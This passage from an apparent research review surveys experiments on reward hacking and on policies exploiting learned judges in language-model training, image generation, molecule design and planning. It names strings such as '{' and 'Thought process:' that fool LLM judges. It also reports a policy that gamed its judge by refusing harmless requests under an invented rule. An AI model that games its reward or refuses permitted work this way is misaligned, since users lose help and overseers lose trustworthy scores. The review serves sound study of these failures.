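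These methods train on a fixed set of comparisons and never sample new outputs to score, so their failure is different from a policy finding outputs that fool a separate network. The comparisons constrain the policy only on the answers people compared. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, equally likely at the start, and the data contain two comparisons of the first two, with one win each. The best fit requires only that those two remain equally probable. A policy that gives each of them 50% fits perfectly, and so does one that gives almost all the probability to the third answer, which appears in no comparison.

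Rafailov and colleagues showed this drift in a toy problem with one comparison between two sequences. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while the compared sequences became less probable. This is close to ordinary overfitting, and a fall in quality alone does not show whether overfitting or exploitation of the judge caused it. The DPO curve is therefore good evidence that finite comparisons underdetermine a judge, but weak evidence that reinforcement learning will find a judge's exploits by sampling.

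*RePO* (2025) reports a similar rise and fall in win rates for a direct method that has no starting policy to measure KL against. The paper replaces KL with the average difference in implicit score between preferred and rejected answers, and Gao and colleagues' law fits the win rates well.

### Replications in 2025 and 2026

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the basic experiment with openly available models. Their gold judge had 7 billion parameters, the judges they trained had 70 or 160 million, and the policy had 410 million. In the first round of training, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. The KL penalty they applied throughout was too small to prevent this. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also describes a decline, with an 8-billion-parameter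 gold judge. The decline came earlier when the small judge had less data and was less accurate, as expected from Gao and colleagues' results.

The pattern also appears when the reward comes from a rubric. In one medical experiment from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score climbed to 72%. In a science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

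In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used much larger judges and got less uniform results. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes. They used its labels to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing. The judges then compared new pairs of stories from a policy, which was trained on their choices with DPO.

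Bigger judges again produced better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. With judges that answered directly, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak gold rating of 1,488 Elo under a judge of its own size and 1,719 under the 14-billion-parameter judge. Several of the best runs peaked near the end of training, at around step 460, so they provide little evidence that ratings would have fallen with more training.

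Policy size mattered more than it had for Gao and colleagues, at least with judges that reasoned. Under one such judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, while the two smallest peaked near the end of training. A more capable policy may have exploited the judge sooner. But Raychev and colleagues counted training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues measured KL, and a policy can peak at an earlier step just because its KL grows faster. The 8-billion-parameter policy also kept improving until step 450 under a judge of the same size that answered directly.

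A more accurate judge did not always train a better policy. An earlier version of a reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of test pairs, but it trained a better policy than a later version that agreed on 82.3%. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that judges with equal test loss are equally robust to optimization. The newer result is evidence against using a test on fixed data to predict how well a judge will train a policy.

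Weakening the penalty raised the peak gold rating in this experiment, from 357 under the strongest setting to 1,122 under the weakest. The policies had evidently not reached the point where moving further lowers quality, so a strong penalty only held back their improvement. A penalty that protects quality in one run can therefore reduce it in another.

### The gold judge is also a learned judge

All the experiments since Stiennon and colleagues' used a model in place of human judges, so the model's scores counted as true quality even when they were wrong. In the riddle example, Gao and colleagues' gold judge scored the pothole answer, selected from 30,000, higher than the correct answer, "A sponge", so the experiment counted the error as an improvement.

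The gold judge's errors are most misleading when the small judges share them. Gao and colleagues' judges all came from the GPT-3 family, and the small ones learned from the gold judge's labels. If the gold judge overrates long answers, the small judges will learn to do the same. A policy that pads its answers will then appear to improve on both scores, and the experiment will underestimate the harm. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that correlation between reward models might limit how well their results transfer, and that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

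The bias could also go in the opposite direction. A heavily optimized policy writes text unlike anything in the gold judge's training data, so the gold score may drop even when people would still like the outputs. The gold judge's labels were also perfectly consistent, whereas human labelers often disagree, and noisier labels would probably make a small judge worse.

Raychev and colleagues checked their gold judge against another model, with inconclusive results. The gold judge usually favoured policies trained by judges that answered directly over those trained by judges that reasoned. When a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compared the best outputs of each kind, it chose those from the policies trained by direct judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one setting, the policy that the gold judge rated highest opened 94% of its stories with the same line, which a person reading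 several of them would notice at once. In a later experiment with LLM judges, a policy learned to fool the gold judge as well.

Stiennon and colleagues' study does not have this problem because people rated the summaries. It covers a single task and an early reward model, but it shows that the rise and fall can occur when human preference is the measure.

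## Experiments that train models against language-model judges

Developers use LLM judges even in mathematics, where a program could compare each answer with a known one. Such programs often reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used checking programs were almost always right when they accepted an answer, but they rejected 14% of the correct ones. A language model can recognize that two differently written answers are equivalent, but it may also accept meaningless answers.

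### Worthless answers that judges accept

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this problem when one of their training runs collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, checked whether the policy's response to each question matched a supplied correct answer. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", but the judge kept marking them correct.

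The team then tried ten strings of this kind, including a colon and a single blank space, on a range of judges and five sets of questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer to between 67% and 91% of the questions, depending on the set. The leading commercial models of the time did better, but GPT-4o still accepted the phrase for up to 29% of the questions in a set, and OpenAI's o1 for up to 34%. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space as the answer to 58% of a set of high-school mathematics problems.

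A normal accuracy test would not have revealed this. Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders on real attempts at the questions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

Huang and colleagues got a very different result for the same model, Qwen2.5-72B, when they tested 13 kinds of worthless answer on 471 mathematics problems. It accepted bare symbols such as "{" only 0.4% of the time. The prompts probably explain much of the gap, because Huang and colleagues left the question out of the prompt for general-purpose judges and told them to reject nonsense. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from their own prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 88% to zero on grade-school problems, but only from 62% to 50% on general reasoning questions. Which exploits work on an LLM judge therefore depends on its instructions as well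 as on the model.

### A flaw that training did not find

These tests show only which outputs a judge accepts. As Turner's objection implies, a policy cannot learn to write "{" unless it already writes it sometimes.

Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, using a program to accept clear matches and a small LLM judge to reconsider whatever the program rejected. With an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the best checkpoint averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when the program graded alone.

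The team then fine-tuned that judge to grade more accurately. On a fixed set of answers that the program had rejected, the judge now recognized 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of its acceptances were right, up from 68%. But after about 450 iterations of training against the improved judge, the reward jumped. The policy had begun to answer with a single "{" or with long gibberish, and its accuracy, as graded by GPT-4o, collapsed.

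The off-the-shelf judge had similar flaws, accepting bare symbols 24% of the time and gibberish 21% of the time, but the policy never exploited them. Huang and colleagues suggested that their policy was not strong enough to do so. That cannot be the whole explanation, because outputting "{" takes no skill and a policy with the same starting weights did exploit the fine-tuned judge.

A third judge, xVerify-3B, gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning first. It accepted about 1% or less of worthless answers of the main kinds. When the team trained a policy against it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grading throughout training.

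### Predicting which exploit comes first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation for the difference between the first two judges. Training reinforces an exploit only when the policy produces it *and* the judge accepts it, so the important quantity is how often both happen. They call this the pattern's *exposure*:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × false-positive rate

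The false-positive rate is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern as a correct answer. In these runs, the policy wrote 256 responses per step. One policy opened 2.1% of its responses with an empty claim that its advanced methods had confirmed the answer, and the judge accepted this 61% of the time, for an exposure of about 3.3 rewarded exploits per step. The judge accepted another pattern, a fake explanation of why the answer was correct, 90% of the time, but the policy wrote it in only 0.6% of responses, for an exposure of about 1.4. The policy exploited the empty claim first, as its higher exposure predicted.

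The team had to plant exploits to test the idea, because their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, produced any of the 14 known exploit patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 responses. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing about a quarter of them with exploit strings. They made different patterns common in different policies, so that the same judge would score policies with different tendencies. They then trained each policy for 300 steps with the judge as the only source of reward and no KL penalty.

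The policy learned to exploit its judge in 12 of the 33 main runs with planted patterns. In all 12, the first pattern to increase sharply was the one with the highest exposure. The highest false-positive rate correctly predicted this pattern in only six of those runs, and the policy's own habits predicted it in only two.

Exposure also predicted when a pattern took off. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in these runs. Lyu and colleagues fitted a curve in which a pattern with an exposure of 2 takes off at around step 138, and one with an exposure of 4 at around step 68. A plausible reason is that a policy needs a certain number of rewarded examples to learn an exploit. The winning patterns had between 234 and 804 rewarded examples by the time they took off.

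Policies rarely see exploits in a quarter of their fine-tuning data, so the team also planted just two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose each pair so that exposure and one other predictor, either the false-positive rate or the policy's habits, predicted different first exploits. Exposure predicted the first exploit correctly in all six of these runs.

The researchers also tried blocking an exploit that had taken over in an earlier run. In two such runs a different exploit took over, and blocking the first one delayed reward hacking by only 10 and 20 steps. Karpathy expected the same thing to happen if a developer patched the "dhdhdhdh" flaw.

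These results help to explain why fine-tuning made Huang and colleagues' judge easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against the original and fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuned judge graded real attempts more accurately (97.9% compared with 93.3%), but it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

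The experiment's results can be used to predict which exploit a policy will learn first when it already produces several, but not to estimate how often ordinary training goes wrong. In three control runs without planted exploits, the policy trained against the judge that was easiest to fool and did not exploit it in 300 steps. In another run without planted exploits, only five of the policy's 76,800 responses were of the relevant kinds. But the policies that Huang and Zhao's teams trained found such strings without planting, so 300 steps without exploitation by a small policy do not show that a judge is safe.

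Newer judges reject many of the strings that earlier judges accepted. Lyu and colleagues tried 14 of these strings. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "{" on 85% of problems but almost never accepted the others. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each string on at most 1.5% of problems. They did not train a policy against Qwen3.8-27B because no planted pattern would have earned enough reward to become common during training.

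### Why exploits took off only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues classed problems as hard if the untrained policy solved them in one or two of eight attempts, and as easy if it solved them in five to seven. They compared 12 pairs of training runs that were identical except that one run used hard problems and the other used easy ones. In seven pairs, the policy exploited its judge only in the run with hard problems, and no pair showed the reverse.

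The training method is the likely reason. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which most of the experiments in this section use, samples several responses to each problem and compares them with one another. Each response receives an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training reinforces it:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a group has eight responses, the judge accepts a share q of them, and each accepted response earns a reward of 1. The advantage of an accepted response is then

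√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

If the judge accepts only one of the eight responses, that response has an advantage of 2.47. If it accepts six, each of those has an advantage of 0.54. On a hard problem, a "{" that the judge accepts is often the only accepted response in its group, so training reinforces it strongly.

Rejected exploits also affect training because they have negative advantages, so on average a pattern is reinforced only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other responses. For example, a "{" with a false-positive rate of 63% would have an average advantage of about +1.1 on hard problems, where the judges initially accepted about 20% of all responses. On easy problems, where they accepted about 65%, its average advantage would be slightly negative and training would make it rarer.

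An exploit can therefore spread during training if it outscores the policy's current answers, even if it scores below the best possible answer. This is much easier on problems that the policy usually fails. The hard and easy problems came from somewhat different sources, though, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

### Judges that reason before they score

Most tasks that need an LLM judge have no reference answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, applied Gao and colleagues' design to such tasks. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general user requests from 0 to 9. The team used about 164,000 of these scores to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned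 to do from the gold judge's reasoning. The team then trained three small language models against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

The judges that scored immediately produced the same curve that Gao and colleagues had found. The judges' scores climbed close to 9 while the gold score rose and then collapsed. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the collapse, but neither the largest judge nor a KL penalty prevented it.

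With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. A test on fixed data would not have predicted this, because the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter immediate judge did (85.9 compared with 87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement).

A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B got high scores by refusing harmless requests, so the scores alone wrongly suggested that reasoning had solved the problem. In all 100 outputs that the team inspected, the policy cited an invented rule that forbade the request, then added text declaring that the refusal was correct. The gold judge continued to reward this strategy after the team rewrote the judge's instructions to target it.

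The strategy also worked on a judge that had no role in the training. In the benchmark Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons, more than Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, which are both far more capable models. It won only 39% on the benchmark's other set of hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, used related tricks to win 91% and 86% on the same two sets. Policies based on the two Qwen models did not do as well.

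A refusal is useless to someone who asked for an essay, so the gold judge in this experiment was as badly wrong as the judge it had helped to train. The rising gold curve measured how well the policy exploited both judges.

The reasoning judges may have learned the gold judge's blind spots along with its standards. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without showing them the gold judge's reasoning, the policies fooled only the training judge, and the gold score collapsed as before. The same happened with an immediate judge that received rubrics written by the gold judge, even though this judge agreed with the gold judge at least as well as any reasoning judge did. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning makes a judge more effective, which is true by their measure, but that measure counts the invented refusals as excellent answers.

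### Rubrics

Developers use rubrics with explicit criteria to try to make a judge harder to fool. Grading with a rubric can still fail if the judge credits a criterion the answer does not meet, or if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

One experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (gpt-oss-120b) to score answers against rubrics. A panel of three frontier models from different companies checked the results. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected.

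With the weak judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training, so by the end the policy was mostly learning to satisfy the judge without meeting the criterion. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Under the weak judge, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters produced nearly the same rise as the 7-billion-parameter one, so the more capable policies did not exploit that judge noticeably faster.

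The weak judge made mostly mundane mistakes, such as crediting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, or treating a claim as present because the context implied it. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but about a seventh as often.

A stronger judge did not fix flaws in the rubrics. On medical questions, the panel compared the policy trained with the stronger judge against the untrained model. Panel members preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by about one point but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.9.

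Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is that rubrics mostly reward answers for including specific content. In their data, 90% of the weight was on such criteria. It is easy to list facts a good answer should mention, but much harder to list every way an answer could mislead or ramble. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the team trained only one policy in each setting.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests a more specific cause. Rubric rewards usually add up the points for each criterion, so a policy can make up for missing the one decision that matters by collecting points for minor advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on new questions. Its score on detailed rubrics like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, which doctors had written to check whether an answer suits the patient's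 situation, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for that case.

Cutting the length of the answers by 42% did not change the second score, so length was not the main problem. Requiring related criteria to be met jointly, without changing their wording, recovered about a third of the drop in that score. Increasing the KL penalty restored the score only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the policy from learning.

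The researchers could also detect the bad incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A policy can increase its reward gradually by naming more items, without first having to produce a rare string such as "{" by chance.

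The damage was not the same in every field. Two LLM judges compared the trained and untrained models' answers without seeing a rubric. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each judge preferred the *untrained* model:

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

The same training recipe made medical answers worse but, according to both judges, improved writing. In science the two judges disagreed almost completely, so at least one of them is a poor measure of quality there. An LLM judge may also prefer polished writing for reasons a human reader would not share.

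The decline described earlier from *Rubric Dropout* appeared in models of every size trained, but it varied by field. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached a peak gold score of 50.3 on science questions but averaged 34.4 over the last 200 steps. Drops on medical questions, measured the same way, were only about three to five points. In every case, the training judge was giving the policies more than 92% of the available reward by the end.

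### Planted flaws, and how much of the claim survives

In most of these experiments, researchers could not know in advance which flaws a judge had. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created the flaws themselves by adding a bonus to a rubric judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself and a rigid format. For each feature, they trained Qwen3-4B once on instruction-following tasks and once on health questions, for a total of eight runs.

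The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It found features sooner if they tended to accompany good answers early in training, probably because learning to answer well also made those features more common. In the other two runs, the policy never adopted the rewarded feature, which was blessings in instruction-following tasks in one run and the rigid format in health questions in the other. Both features were rare in those settings, and Wang and colleagues think the policy might have found them with much more training.

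These runs also show how much harm the exploits did. On a health benchmark, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a planted flaw raised this to 47.4. The policy that exploited particular words scored 44.4 and the one that exploited blessings scored 43.2, so both gained less than the policy trained without a flaw but were no worse than the untrained model. The policy that praised its own answers fell to 36.1. On an instruction-following benchmark, all three policies that exploited a bonus scored below the untrained model.

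Experiments with LLM judges therefore give good support to version (b) of the claim, that ordinary training finds exploits, but only when two conditions hold. The policy must already produce the exploit, or something that leads to it, often enough for training to reinforce it, and the judge must reward it more than the policy's other outputs. Where either condition failed, policies went through entire training runs without exploiting the judges' known flaws. Rubric rewards easily meet both conditions because every language model already pads answers with relevant-sounding items.

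Karpathy's range of 20 to 100 steps does not hold generally. Exploitation began at step 40 in one of Lyu and colleagues' runs with planted patterns and at about step 450 in Huang and colleagues' run, while Liu and colleagues' policies took 700 steps or more to discover the invented refusals. Many of these runs had no KL penalty, so they may overstate the risk in more cautious training. But when researchers added one, it either failed to prevent the collapse or prevented it by halting learning.

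Version (c), that the harm outweighs the gain, held in some runs but not others, even when the policy had clearly learned an exploit. The outcome depended on the task, the exploit and when training stopped. These experiments cannot settle version (a), that every judge has exploits. No policy exploited xVerify in Huang and colleagues' run or in six of Lyu and colleagues' runs. But xVerify only compares short answers with a known solution, and neither team searched for exploits beyond the patterns it had already listed and those its policies happened to produce.

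## The same pattern outside language models

None of the four premises behind the claim involves language, so if they hold, search should also find exploits in networks that grade pictures or molecules, or that predict the results of a robot's actions. Images are a good place to start because researchers can change every pixel directly, which lets them look for exploits that no image generator would produce.

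### Pictures that maximize a classifier's confidence

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran this kind of search on LeNet, which reads handwritten digits with an error rate below 1%, and AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They started from random pixels, made random changes, and kept any image that raised the network's confidence in some class. Within 50 rounds they had static that LeNet identified as particular digits with 99.99% confidence.

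AlexNet was harder to fool this way. After 20,000 rounds, its median confidence across the classes was about 22%, although 45 classes had an image above 99%. The team then restricted the search to images drawn by a small network that tends to produce regular shapes and repeated patterns. Median confidence reached 88% after 5,000 rounds, and most of the images were still unrecognizable. The same drawing method had produced recognizable objects on a website where people picked the images they liked, so the method was not what made these images unrecognizable.

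Nguyen and colleagues also showed the images to a second copy of each network, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The second AlexNet gave the same label to 64% of the images, but both copies were at least 99% confident in only 6%. Some exploits therefore work on only one network, while others depend on something that both networks learned from the data.

Retraining on the fooling images helped AlexNet but not LeNet. The team added the images to the training data as a separate class and searched for new ones. AlexNet's median confidence fell from 88% to 12%, but new images still reached 99.99% confidence on LeNet after 15 rounds of retraining. The team suspected that this was because patterned images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

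Changing the search method can produce good pictures even when the judge stays the same. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) used CLIP, a family of networks that score how well an image matches a caption. Adjusting the pixels directly to raise the score produced noise. Fort and Whitaker then built each image as a sum of layers, with resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers together while randomly shifting the image and adding noise. After 100 steps, this produced recognizable volcanoes and winter streets. Images that exploited CLIP still existed, but the new search reached real pictures first. It still found some exploits, so Fort and Whitaker had to penalize written text to stop the images from spelling out their captions.

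Changing the judge can also help. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that CLIP models trained to resist adversarial examples produce better images when researchers search for images that score highly.

### Image generators trained on preference scores

A text-to-image model already makes plausible pictures when reinforcement learning begins, so training it resembles training a language model more closely than a search over raw pixels does. It can still find exploits. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an early case in which a model trained to draw a given number of animals learned to write the number in the picture, and the vision-language model acting as judge accepted this.

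Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small image generator, Janus-Pro-1B, with four rewards: a model of human preference, an object detector, both together, and a model that checks whether the image matches the prompt. Training on one reward usually improved that reward's own measure and worsened others. All four trained generators produced distorted objects, such as duplicated limbs and impossible tennis rackets. Eight existing judges detected such faults poorly. Given pairs of clean and faulty images, they preferred the clean one between 39% and 68% of the time, where 50% is chance.

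The same paper contains evidence that training did more good than harm. On the WISE benchmark, the four trained models scored between 0.41 and 0.48 for realism, compared with 0.36 for the untrained model. Their overall scores were also higher.

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, used much stronger models and far more data. They trained their judge on about five million votes from Arena, a site where people compare images without knowing which model made them. When they trained the generator FLUX.2 with this judge as the only reward, the judge's score kept rising while image quality soon levelled off and then fell. A Gemini model preferred the best trained checkpoint to the original FLUX.2 only 50.7% of the time. For a second generator, Ideogram 4, the figure was 26.6%.

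The team then added checklists. Another model used them to check that the image contained what the user asked for and, for strict requests, nothing else. The win rates rose to 64.2% and 55.3%. In blind human votes, the new FLUX.2 scored 57 Elo points higher than the original, which is equivalent to winning about 58% of comparisons. Ideogram 4 gained about 20 points, only slightly more than the margin of error.

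The improved FLUX.2 had still learned exploits through ordinary training, as version (b) of the claim predicts. When the team examined 205 of its failures, they repeatedly found unrequested garbled text and photographic images where the prompt asked for an illustration. People still preferred the trained model, contrary to version (c).

The strength of the search also matters here. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) rewarded an image generator for writing requested words legibly, using text-recognition software rather than a model of human preference to score the text. They checked overall image quality with a separate preference model, HPSv3.

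| | Text score | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 |
| Trained without a KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 |
| Trained with a KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 |

The penalty kept about four-fifths of the gain in the text score and prevented the fall in quality. Stopping the unpenalized run early might have worked just as well, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but this comparison does not test that.

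### Molecules and the held-out predictor

Chemists use learned predictors to estimate whether a molecule will act on a chosen protein, because laboratory tests are slow. A generator can then search for molecules that the predictor rates highly. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) re-examines an experiment by Renz and colleagues that measured how much of the gain from such a search is real.

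The experiment divides the known molecules into two halves and trains three predictors. Predictor A learns from one half and guides the search. Predictor B learns from the same half with a different random seed, and predictor C learns from the other half. If all three give the same average score at the start, the rise in A's score splits into

(A − B) + (B − C) + (C − starting score)

The terms divide A's gain into the part peculiar to predictor A, the part peculiar to its half of the data, and the part that also appears in C, which uses separate data. If the scores start at 0.1 and end at 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C, then A gains 0.8 but C gains only 0.3, so about 62% of A's gain is suspect.

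In Renz and colleagues' runs, A's score climbed while the other two lagged far behind and sometimes fell. Langevin and colleagues found a similar gap without any search, so such a gap need not come from a search exploiting A. They set aside some of the known molecules, added close variants, and scored them with all three predictors. For EGFR, a protein that some cancer drugs target, A gave its highest-rated molecules scores of 0.5 to 0.6, while C scored them below 0.2. The predictors had little to learn from, since only 40 of the 842 molecules in the EGFR data were active.

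The team then calculated the scores B and C would be expected to give molecules at each level of A's score. The generated molecules' scores did not fall below the expected range. On new tasks where the predictors agreed from the start, the search did not produce the failure. The raw gap measures how far A overrates the chosen molecules, but some of it is the ordinary optimizer's curse. Only a gap larger than the one on known molecules is evidence that the search found molecules on which A is unusually unreliable. Like a gold judge, C misses any error it shares with A, such as overrating greasy molecules.

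Recent work has tried to restrict the search to molecules for which the predictors are reliable. In *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) searched for EGFR drugs using predictors of activity, stability in the body and ability to cross membranes. Without restrictions, the search produced molecules with good predicted properties that looked nothing like known EGFR drugs. The team then gave zero reward to any molecule too different from a predictor's training data. The new designs had strong predicted activity and shared a core structure with known EGFR drugs, and one was an approved drug. Rediscovering an approved drug is good evidence that the restricted search can find effective molecules, but weaker evidence that its unfamiliar designs would work.

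Staying close to known molecules makes it hard to find better ones. In *Active Learning Enables Generation of Molecules that Advance the Known Pareto Front*, Antoniuk, Li and colleagues (2025) instead ran quantum-chemistry simulations on newly generated molecules and retrained the predictor on the results. Of the methods they compared, only this one produced molecules with properties beyond the range of the original data, by up to 0.44 standard deviations. Its molecules were also 3.5 times as likely to be stable as those from the next-best method.

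Simulators can also be exploited, so fresh data from a simulator help only to the extent that the simulator is accurate. Docking programs, for example, estimate how well a molecule fits into a protein. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* describes how a generator can raise the docking score by attaching long, flexible chains that touch more of the protein but make the molecule a worse drug.

Laboratory tests avoid this problem, but they are rare in this literature. The review *Combating Antibacterial Resistance* describes a project that scored how unfamiliar each molecule was to the predictor. Tests on two proteins of medical interest found seven active compounds that had little in common with the training molecules, so a learned predictor can apparently be useful for molecules somewhat unlike its training data. Still, choosing from a list of candidates optimizes the score less strongly than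 training a generator on it, and *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* describes training a generator as riskier for that reason.

### Q-learning and the maximum of noisy estimates

In Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, even a tiny search produces errors. The method keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

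reward + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions available there, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The estimates act as a learned judge of actions, and taking the maximum searches for the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose that m actions are all truly worth zero and that each estimate has an independent error, equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. On average, m random points divide a line into m + 1 equal gaps, so the highest point lies m/(m + 1) of the way along. The highest estimate therefore averages

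−1 + 2m/(m + 1) = (m − 1)/(m + 1)

This is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten, although each estimate is right on average.

The update then copies this excess into the estimate for the previous state, where it can grow. If every state has ten such actions and new errors of the same size keep appearing, the shared bias B settles where B = γ(B + 0.82). With γ at 0.99, B is about 81, even though every true value is zero. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) proves more generally that if the initial errors average zero, later estimates are never too low on average.

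*Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) credits Sebastian Thrun and colleagues with identifying the problem, and attributes it to using the same estimates to choose an action and to value it. In this example, a second set of estimates with independent errors removes the bias, because the chosen action's second estimate averages zero. The second set serves the same purpose as the held-out predictor in drug design.

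Bias in the estimates does harm only when some actions are overrated more than others, because an equal bias would leave their ranking the same. Uneven bias makes the system waste time on overrated actions, but when it tries one, it receives a lower reward than predicted and lowers the estimate. Ordinary Q-learning therefore keeps correcting its own judge, which a policy trained against a frozen reward model cannot do.

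### Planners that exploit a learned world

Some systems learn a *world model*, which predicts what will happen after each action, and use it to plan. A plan can then look good only because the prediction is wrong. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes an example with a simulated robot arm that moves cubes. One world model predicted that a cube would attach itself to the arm even when the gripper missed it. The planner chose such grasps, and they failed.

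The team ran the planner, added its attempts to the world model's training data, and retrained both. On harder tasks, this raised the success rate from 83.4% to 88.6%. With a different world model, two rounds of this process raised it from 66.6% to 84.8%. The planner succeeded most of the time even before retraining, so a world model with a serious exploit was still useful.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the earlier theorem on hackable rewards to world models, nearly all of which rank some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. Because the reversal may be tiny, the paper also works out how far ahead a planner can look before a large one becomes possible. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the model and reality cannot favour opposite policies by more than ε each while the planning horizon is at most

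H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

where δ is the model's largest error in the probability of any next event. With ε at 1, an error of 1% gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.01% gives 101. A model 100 times as accurate thus allows plans only about nine times as long. This is a guarantee against the worst case, and many planners could safely look further.

Short plans seem to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual rewards on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, probably because the system planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. *Back on Track* (2026) keeps candidate plans close to what an existing policy would do, which reduced but did not eliminate exploitation of the world model.

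### Search space, search strength and fresh data

| Case | Search space | Strength of search | Fresh data for the judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling AlexNet | Regular images | 5,000 rounds | None at first | Unrecognizable images |
| Layered search on CLIP | All images | 100 steps | None | Recognizable images |
| FLUX.2 on votes alone | Images the generator can make | Up to 150 rounds of training | None | No gain, then decline |
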